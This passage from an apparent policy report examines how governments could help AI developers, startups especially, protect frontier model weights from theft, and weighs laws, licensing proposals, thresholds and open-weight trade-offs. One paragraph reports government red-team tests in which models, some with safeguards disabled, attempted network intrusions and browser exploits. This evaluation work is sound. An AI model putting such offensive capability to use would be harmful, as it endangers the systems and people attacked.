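|---|---|---|
| Attack simulation | Defence contractors, through the National Security Agency (NSA); public and private organisations, through CISA | Few qualified teams |
| Threat intelligence | Mostly defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure | Secrecy and relevance |
| Staff vetting | Port workers and, in the past, chemical plants | Legal powers, backlogs and privacy |

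The NSA's attack simulations and other security services are free for defence contractors. A startup with a Pentagon contract may already qualify, and Mitch and colleagues propose extending free attack simulations to all American frontier developers. These services don't bring a company to any particular security level or provide chips for training, but they could spare it from hiring some of the rarest specialists.

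Nevo's quarterly exercises would need far more attack-simulation teams than the government can spare. Ten developers would need 40 exercises a year, which four teams could run if each exercise took one month. If each took eight months, like the CISA exercise described earlier, it would take 27 teams working all year. A government short of teams would probably test the most valuable models first, and those usually belong to incumbents.

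Developers may also hesitate to let officials attack their networks, since the results could expose trade secrets or bring more regulation. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with a "purple team", in which the government's attackers work openly with the company's defenders. This could be especially useful to a startup, whose few security staff would see how a skilled attacker works and could fix weaknesses immediately.

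Governments could vet AI researchers by extending full security clearances to them, but only citizens could get them. A background check without a clearance could include foreign researchers, though officials would first need new legal powers. The simplest option is for a developer to submit names and receive a pass or fail for each. Chemical plants once had to check workers against the government's terrorism database in a similar way, and the checks identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism who had sought access.

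A check that reports only pass or fail could do a lot of harm when spies are rare. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 is a spy, and the check catches half of all spies but wrongly fails 1% of everyone else. Among 20,000 applicants, it would catch ten of the 20 spies and reject about 200 innocent people. A large company can investigate further before rejecting someone, but a startup without investigators would have to trust the result, so it would have a greater need for an explanation or an appeal process.

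Intelligence sharing works best when officials know what a company needs. Mitch and colleagues recommend a single government contact for AI developers, which would help startups without staff to deal with several agencies. They also discuss a group in which developers would warn each other about attacks, which the Trump administration included in its July 2025 AI plan. Other industries have such groups, but in one survey only 17% of security practitioners who used threat intelligence said these groups were their main source of it.

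A cleared employee also needs an approved room to read a secret warning. MITRE found that companies cannot rely on sharing these rooms or on one agency accepting another's approval, so they build more rooms than they need. It recommends that the Pentagon keep a register of its approved rooms, open more government reading rooms to companies and make it easier to rent classified computing as a service. A startup could use a reading room instead of building its own, but it would still need the clearances. These rooms are designed for people and documents and could not house a frontier training run.

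### Published designs and funded components

Publishing a design costs the government the same however many developers use it. NIST's draft analysis of AI data centre security, which was open for comment until 25 September 2026, includes a model layout for such a data centre. The draft is voluntary, but government buyers may later require companies to follow the final version, as they have with other NIST publications, according to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*. The draft divides responsibility among the data centre's operator, its tenants and the owners of the models, with more emphasis on the operator, which would suit a small developer that rents its computers.

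A developer with few security staff may also struggle to choose which security standard to follow. The agenda for a July 2026 workshop at NIST listed the draft SL5 standard, RAND's SL3 standard and a separate framework from CAISI (NIST, 2026). A developer that followed one might have to redo work if the government later required another.

The existing designs also have gaps. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 of RAND's measures with five existing standards and found that none of the standards covered several of the measures in detail, including hardware protection for weights in use. They recommend public funding for large-scale tests of confidential computing, and pilot projects for devices that limit outgoing data. Government agencies that need secure computing could build the first prototypes.

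Software tools could help small developers even more. Nevo wants DARPA to develop ways for organisations without specialists to prove software correct. If a startup's ordinary engineers could use a free tool to complete a proof that would otherwise take an expert team two years, the government would have spared the startup both the expense and the need to hire specialists.

### One facility, one target

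A public data centre shared by ten developers would hold ten models worth stealing, but it could still make theft less likely. As the earlier table showed, ten independent developers with a 10% risk each have a 65% chance of at least one theft between them. Moving them into one building lowers that chance if the building's own risk is below 65%. A break-in might expose all ten models, but if they are about equally capable, a thief gains most from the first. The facility could also isolate the developers from one another, so that a thief would have to break in more than once to steal them all.

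Sabotage is a more serious problem for a shared site, because one attack could stop all ten developers. Help Net Security reports that on 1 March 2026, Iran targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from a drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks caused regional outages. An American site would be harder to reach, but its location would be widely known, and shielded rooms and encryption would not protect it from explosives.

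Repairs could take a long time. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports a warning that China, which makes many generators and transformers, might delay replacement parts if it thought the United States was close to superintelligence. IAPS recommends that the Commerce Department map data centre supply chains and discourage buying such parts from China.

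The government could build two or three smaller sites far apart and stock its own spare parts. Each site would need its own guards and inspections, which would reduce the savings from sharing. It would be cheaper to keep an encrypted copy of each model at a distant site and store the key somewhere else. Developers would still lose time after an attack, but they could recover their models, and a thief who found the copy could not use it without the key.

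### Control over access

If a public facility were the only affordable way for a startup to meet a mandatory standard, denying the startup a place would in effect forbid it to train its model. Officials could favour companies with political connections or demand changes to a model in return for access. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want governments to avoid creating any regulatory apparatus likely to be misused, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. They were writing about automated AI research, but a public facility with a long queue could easily be misused too.

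Supporters can answer that a legal eligibility test would give the government power over training even if it built no facility, and that a public facility would at least help startups pass the test. This is a good reply, but officials may have more discretion over a queue for a public facility than over a published standard. An independent panel could decide who gets in, give its reasons and hear appeals. The government could also accept any private site that met the standard, so that a rejected startup had an alternative.

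Incumbents might take most of the computing time even without favouritism, because they can pay more and fill a large facility immediately. To help entrants, a government would have to reserve time for them, perhaps by giving priority to developers with no other secure site.

A government would also have to decide how to divide the machine. Suppose six entrants share 50,000 chips as fast as Isambard-AI's, and each needs 10²⁶ operations. If each gets a sixth of the chips, all six finish after almost a year. If they take turns using all the chips, the first finishes in two months and the last in almost a year, so five finish sooner and the last finishes no later. But each developer also needs chips for experiments between turns, and those with later turns might prefer to pay an ordinary cloud company and accept less protection, if the law allowed it.

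### Slow construction

Public construction would have to keep up with a very fast-growing industry. Some analysts expect the hyperscalers' capital spending to pass $1 trillion by 2027, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. If the computing power needed for the largest training runs tripled every year, a facility designed for the largest run and opened four years later would have only 1/81 of the computing power that a leading run then needed.

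The government could avoid much of this gap by buying the chips last, since the walls, shielding and power connections take years to build. If it chose the chips a year before opening, the facility would have a third of the necessary computing power instead of 1/81, provided the building had enough electricity and cooling for the newer chips. The government could also rent part of a commercial data centre and pay for the extra protection, though the entrants would then depend on the cloud company that owned it.

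Lending specialists and publishing designs should be faster than building public data centres, but even documents take time to write. NIST notes that the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST released its first draft a year later. A startup that reaches the frontier in 2027 is therefore more likely to get a free attack simulation than a place in a public SL5 data centre.

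### Helping more developers reach the frontier

Public help could make theft more likely if it allowed more companies to train frontier models. Suppose three incumbents each have a 10% chance of losing their model, which makes the chance of at least one theft 27%. The effect of two entrants depends on what they would have done without the public facility:

| Situation | Chance of at least one theft |
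|---|---|
| The entrants don't train | 27% |
| They train in a public facility, with a 2% risk each | 30% |
| They train with weak protection of their own, with a 20% risk each | 53% |

If the entrants would have trained models without the facility, it cuts the overall risk of theft from 53% to 30%. If a strict mandate would have stopped them, the facility raises that risk from 27% to 30%, but the country gains two competitors. These figures depend on thefts being independent, so a flaw in the shared facility could change the result.

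Protecting a model from theft doesn't stop its developer from selling it to people who misuse it, so the government could require safety tests before release as a condition of access to secure computing. It could also subsidise only the security, with developers paying the market price for chips and the public paying for the shielding and inspections. Training a frontier model would then cost an entrant about as much as on an ordinary cloud.

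A public SL5 data centre would do little for developers that plan to publish their weights, because it could protect a model from theft only until the developer published it. Some of the incumbents' strongest rivals publish their weights, so they would gain much less from such a facility than a startup that kept its weights secret.

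## Laws and proposals that make security a condition of training

Public help with security would matter most to entrants if the law required strong protection before a developer could train a frontier model. At the start of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States had such a law. The EU requires developers of the riskiest models to protect them adequately, while the American states with frontier AI laws mostly require the largest developers to explain how they protect their models.

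### What current law requires

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes. The developer must then provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. This duty began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. Models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply, which gives incumbents a grace period that entrants with new models don't get.

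The Act doesn't define "adequate". A voluntary code of practice published in July 2025 requires each developer that signs it to name the attackers it intends to stop, but doesn't set a level on RAND's scale. The code waives its security duties for any model less capable than one that people can already download. It also lets small and medium-sized companies comply in simpler ways. Under the EU's usual definition, a startup with fewer than 250 employees and little revenue can qualify however much it spends on chips, so the simpler rules could apply to a developer with a frontier model.

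California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had over $500 million in revenue the year before. They must publish and follow a plan that covers, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. The law sets no minimum level of protection, so a company can comply by carrying out a modest plan. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar, and Illinois' SB 315 adds outside audits.

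None of these laws requires a developer to prove that its weights are secure before it starts training. The European Commission can restrict the sale of a model or order its withdrawal, but that power has less force over a model that a company keeps for its own use. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the American advocacy group ARI, argues more broadly that no existing law or current proposal requires safety practices that adequately address the risks. That is a fair description of the state laws, but it overlooks the EU's cybersecurity standard and several proposals that would let a regulator refuse permission to train.

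Two companies have imposed such a condition on themselves. In August 2026, OpenAI paused work that fell short of its own security requirements. Anthropic later raised the security standards it must meet before training its next generation of models and postponed the training. Mathur reports that no incident prompted the decision. These cases show that a leading developer can survive a security delay, but the conditions are no more binding than the promise Anthropic withdrew.

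### Proposals that could stop a training run

Mitch and colleagues' SAFE-AI regime would need an act of Congress. Under it, a regulator within the Commerce Department could set security standards and sort developers into tiers by training compute. The costs in the table are rough estimates that assume renting Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour each and using 40% of their peak speed.

| Tier | Operations used in training | Cost of one training run | Main duties |
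|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Below 10²³ | Under $140,000 | Register the model, meet baseline measures, self-certify |
| 2 | 10²³ to 10²⁶ | $140,000 to $140 million | Write a security plan, pass a yearly audit |
| 1 | Above 10²⁶ | Over $140 million | Also plan for attacks by states, report continuously and undergo government attack simulations |

The baseline would roughly match SL3, and the top tier's goals would fall between SL3 and SL4. At $4.4 million, the earlier rough figure for the labour in RAND's SL3 list, meeting the baseline would add 3% to the cost of a $140 million training run but 31% to that of a $14 million one. For a $140,000 run, security would cost about 31 times as much as the chips. Mitch and colleagues call their thresholds illustrative and want duties in proportion to risk, so they probably don't intend a university to pay that much. A real law would need a much lighter bottom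 tier or a minimum size for the runs it covers.

Under SAFE-AI, a developer that failed an audit would have, for example, 30 days to fix critical weaknesses and 90 days to fix moderate ones. If it missed a deadline, the regulator could fine it, publish its failure or, after repeated or severe violations, halt its training. SAFE-AI would not require permission before each training run.

This would give an entrant time to improve its security while it kept working, but the model would remain exposed. If a developer has a 20% chance of losing its model over a year, the chance is about 2% over 30 days and 5% over 90 days.

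The fines would also affect small and large developers differently. Mitch and colleagues suggest a cap of around 2% of annual revenue, or up to $1 billion for a company with $50 billion in revenue. For a startup with $100 million in revenue and a $2 billion compute budget, the cap would be $2 million, far less than strong security costs. So the regulator could influence that startup only by threatening to stop its training.

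*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a true eligibility test, based on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. For models above a large compute threshold, it would work like this:

1. The developer describes the planned model, its timetable and how capable it expects the model to become. The regulator verifies the agreed safety and security measures, then grants a "Training Authorization".
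2. While the regulator monitors training, it lists the requirements for legal release, and the developer plans an experiment to demonstrate each one.
3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator issues a card that sets out how the developer may release it and which security measures must continue.

*Certified Safe* cites the safety record of American commercial aviation, which had only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. But engineers know far more about why aircraft crash than about why AI models become dangerous. The proposal also lists reliable experiments and a usable set of requirements among the main unsolved problems.

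ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, also proposes compulsory licences. Its *US DIP brief* proposes a licence for any training run above 10²⁵ operations, together with security standards for developing AI. Its *UK DIP brief* adds a separate licence for data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second. About 100 H100 chips can do that, so many small cloud companies would need a licence, even though 100 chips running at full speed would take more than three years to complete 10²⁵ operations. The requirement could leave entrants with fewer places to rent computers.

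*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes starting with risk assessments before training and adding better cyber, physical and personnel security in a later phase. Access to advanced chips would be a key incentive to take part. Withholding chips would be easier to enforce than a fine, since a developer cannot train without them, but it would also give whoever controls the chips great power over entrants.

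*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), an unsigned American policy document, resembles these proposals but does not explicitly bar training. Government agencies would have six months to publish a scale of hazard levels and the safeguards required at each, as the United States already does for nuclear sites and laboratories that handle germs. Federal examiners would then work inside the leading companies and test whether the safeguards protected each model from theft. The document doesn't specify what an examiner could do if a company failed the test and kept training.

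The leading companies disagree about how much power a regulator should have. Mathur writes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants developers to assess security risks before training and regulators to be able to block training if the risks are unacceptable. Anthropic's draft bill is narrower. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department could only ask a federal judge to halt a model's release or use, and would have to show a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Under OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, CAISI's role would be to test models and recommend changes, but "not to approve or block deployments".

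Debate in Congress has mostly been about the release of models. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes Senator Maria Cantwell's plan for federal standards and independent audits before developers release a model. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a draft bill that would also override state AI laws. By late November, both parties supported some compulsory framework for frontier developers, but Crowell & Moring judged in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government made any law uncertain.

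### Choosing which developers to cover

A revenue threshold is easy to check and spares most startups. Anthropic's June 2026 framework would cover developers that train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. A startup with $400 million in revenue and $900 million in research spending would be exempt, yet it could afford several training runs of 10²⁶ operations, and the theft of its model might be as dangerous as the theft of an incumbent's.

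A threshold based on the previous year's revenue, as in California, can also take effect late. A developer that grows from $100 million to $5 billion in one year may hold a frontier model for months before the main duties apply. The delay helps the developer compete, but the model could be stolen during those months.

Compute is a better guide to capability than revenue, though Moonshot came close to GPT-5's capability with about an eleventh of the compute. A threshold high enough to exempt ordinary developers can therefore also exempt an efficient developer near the frontier. A lower threshold would cover that developer, along with many harmless models.

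Testing a model's capabilities comes closest to measuring its danger, for the same reasons that it makes sense to judge a reactor by the harm an attack could do. But protection has to begin before training ends, when the finished model can't yet be tested. A regulator could use compute to decide which developers must submit a capability forecast, then use the forecast and repeated tests during training to decide how much security they need.

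Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 developers pass the compute threshold and five of them are training dangerous models. If strong security has a fixed cost of $500 million, requiring it of all 30 costs $15 billion. Testing all 30 at $2 million each and requiring strong security only of the five costs $2.56 billion. Most of the saving goes to smaller developers, but the tests have to be good enough not to miss a dangerous model.

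Developers also need to know the thresholds in advance. An executive order of June 2026 set up reviews of models up to 30 days before release, but the White House has kept the criteria secret. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes publishing the thresholds and classifying only the tests, much as export rules for encryption have long done. Secret thresholds are worse for entrants than for established developers because entrants have fewer contacts in government to ask.

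### Checklists and goals

A security standard can list the measures a developer must take, such as building a fence around a data centre, or state the result the developer must achieve, such as keeping intruders away from the servers. Mitch and colleagues compared seven American security regimes and found that each approach has drawbacks for small organisations.

Because a list of required security measures is rigid, a company may have to pay for some it doesn't need. For example, a university that keeps dangerous chemicals in one building gains little from fencing its whole campus. But a list is easier to follow. One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the detailed rules for classified information were easier to understand and comply with because they left little doubt about what to do.

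A rule that sets a goal lets a company choose the cheapest way to reach it, but the company must then analyse its own risks, write a plan and convince an inspector. Small American health care providers struggled to complete the risk assessments that a medical privacy law required, because they lacked experts and found the rules complicated. Flexible standards can therefore burden small firms, even though regulators often adopt them to spare those firms.

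The nuclear industry's experience seems to point the other way, since small reactors stand to gain from replacing a fixed number of guards with a test of harm. The difference is in the size of the saving. If *C* is the cost of following the list, *M* the cost of a cheaper alternative and *A* the cost of proving that the alternative works, flexibility helps when

*M* + *A* < *C*.

A reactor operator that saves millions of dollars on guards every year can afford an expensive analysis, but an AI startup might spend $2 million proving that it could safely replace one listed security measure and save only $1 million by replacing it.

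The payment card industry's security standard lists detailed measures but accepts an alternative if a company can show that it achieves the same objective. An AI standard could give developers the same choice. Those that want certainty could follow the list, while those with an unusual site or a better idea could seek an exception. A startup would then pay for the analysis needed to support an alternative only when the savings justified it.

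Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend starting with broad principles under close supervision and moving to specific rules as knowledge improves. They reason that developers currently know more about safety than regulators do. They also assume that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, and say that more specific rules might be preferable if they cannot. The assumption is plausible for Google but less so for an entrant whose investors want to know the price of compliance before they pay for chips. For SL3, experts largely agree on the measures, so regulators have little reason not to list them. For SL5, a fixed list could easily require the wrong measures.

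### Who checks, and how long they may take

Brundage (2026) argues that somebody other than the developer has to check its security, because outsiders lack reliable ways to judge whether leading developers' claims are accurate. Self-certification has failed in health care as well as defence. When the US health department began auditing medical organisations on its own initiative, it found that many lacked basic safeguards for patients' records.

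AI should be easier to inspect in one respect, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. The government can visit only a few of the more than a million organisations that the medical privacy law covers. Inspectors could visit every frontier AI company and adapt their demands to each, though the shortage of qualified inspectors is again the limit.

The choice of certifier also affects competition. AI companies would fund Demis Hassabis's proposed standards body, so incumbents would pay for an organisation that judges their rivals. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* reports that independent experts would hold a majority on its board, which would reduce this conflict of interest. Start-ups would be exempt from its tests.

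A government certifier has no rival product to protect, but it may use its power for other purposes. In June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, even inside the United States. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone. De Mooy puts the shutdown at 19 days. An incumbent can survive losing its best products for that long, but a startup with one model might not, so appeals against a refusal to certify would have to be quick.

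Deadlines matter for the same reason. *Certified Safe* reports that a 1938 law gave the US Food and Drug Administration 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and that Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962 after the thalidomide disaster. A deadline protects applicants from waiting indefinitely, but one that is too short may force a regulator to approve something it hasn't understood. In AI, only a few months separate the leading American companies, so a developer could lose its place at the frontier during a 180-day wait.

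The regulator could save time by approving a developer's site and staff before the developer is ready to train. It would then need only a short check before each run to confirm that nothing important had changed and that the security was strong enough for the new model. Both incumbents and entrants would benefit, but an incumbent with approved sites could start its next run while an entrant was still waiting for its first approval. Giving entrants priority for inspections would reduce that advantage.

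### When the duty starts

Thieves are likely to target unreleased models, so the duty to secure a model has to start before training begins.

An entrant that must pass inspection before training has to pay for security before it has a model to sell or knows whether the model will work. Suppose investors would spend $500 million on security for a finished model that is certain to earn money, but think an untrained one has only a 50% chance of success. Securing the untrained model would then carry a 50% chance of losing the whole $500 million, unless another developer could use the site.

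The required security level could instead rise during training. A developer might begin at SL3 and have to reach SL4 before the model passed a set threshold of capability or compute. The developer could then abandon a disappointing model before paying for SL4. This works for measures that a developer can add quickly, such as tighter limits on access, but not for shielded buildings and secure chips, which it has to order years earlier. A developer that reached the threshold before meeting SL4 would also have to stop training and leave its chips idle.

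### How high to set the bar

An SL5 test applied in December 2026 would exclude the incumbents too, so it would amount to a ban on frontier training in any country that adopted it. An SL3 test would exclude careless developers without closing the market, since SL3 is affordable and, by RAND's estimate, takes no more than a year to reach. But developers that passed would still be exposed to the state attacks that prompted the idea of an eligibility test.

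Requiring SL4 might give incumbents an advantage over entrants, because the best-protected developers have already begun some of its measures and a newcomer would have begun none. A government that wants to require SL4 without that effect has to announce the requirement early and give every developer the same time to prepare.

It could also require every developer to match the best security any competitor has achieved. That would keep the standard realistic but let one rich company raise it for all the others. The rule might also discourage that company from improving its security if it expected the improvement to become mandatory.

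For SL5, the government could give developers perhaps three years to comply, starting when an independent inspector certifies the first working facility, which might be a public pilot. An entrant would know that the standard was achievable and could copy the pilot's design, and no incumbent could decide by itself when the rule began. But frontier models would have weaker protection until then.

### Secrecy and open weights

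Every design described so far assumes that the developer wants to keep its weights secret. A developer that publishes its weights cannot meet a permanent duty of secrecy, however much it spends on security.

The existing laws avoid this conflict. California's rule covers only unreleased weights, and the European code's security duties end when the developer publishes the weights. The code still requires the developer to keep the model's overall risks acceptable, so publishing a dangerous model could still violate the code. Hassabis's proposal covers both open and closed models, but it would test what they can do and wouldn't require secrecy.

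Supporters of secrecy point out that it makes little sense to spend heavily on keeping a model from one state and then give it to everyone. If *p* is the chance that a thief would have taken the weights anyway, *H* the harm that access to them would cause and *O* the extra public benefit of publishing, publication is worthwhile when

*O* > (1 − *p*) × *H*.

With a 20% chance of theft and $20 billion of harm, the benefits of publishing would have to exceed $16 billion. The true figure would be higher, because a state that steals a model may keep it to itself, while criminals can download a published one. If an equally capable model is already available, publishing another adds little danger, so *H* is close to zero.

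Tests of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026 give some support to both sides. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government testers had it try to break into a simulated company network. K3 succeeded in one attempt out of ten, and the strongest closed models in six or seven. On 41 recent flaws in browser software, K3 never gained full control, while the best closed models did on about 20. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, as a thief would. Keeping those models' weights secret therefore still denied attackers a large advantage. But K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, and nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

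Permanence is also why many users want open weights. When Anthropic disabled its models in June, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open models as one safeguard against another such decision, though they warn that governments could restrict these too. Tang Jie, who founded the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access rather than technical barriers, according to TechCentral. That argument is strongest for defence, since a hospital can use a downloaded model to find flaws in its own software without asking a foreign company. It is less convincing for biological weapons, because an attacker may need to succeed only once and defenders may need years to prepare.

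Developers of open models may accept rules other than secrecy. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, worked with the safety organisation Concordia AI on *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). A regulator could require such developers to protect their weights until an outside test had shown that publication was safe enough. They would need that protection anyway, to stop someone from tampering with a file that thousands of organisations will download.

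If a model failed the test, its developer could sell access while keeping the weights secret, and publish them once defenders had prepared or similar models had become common. The delay would hurt the developer commercially, because a model four months behind the frontier when training ended would be ten months behind after a six-month wait. During that wait, the developer would have to pay for the same security as a closed competitor, perhaps without the revenue to cover it.
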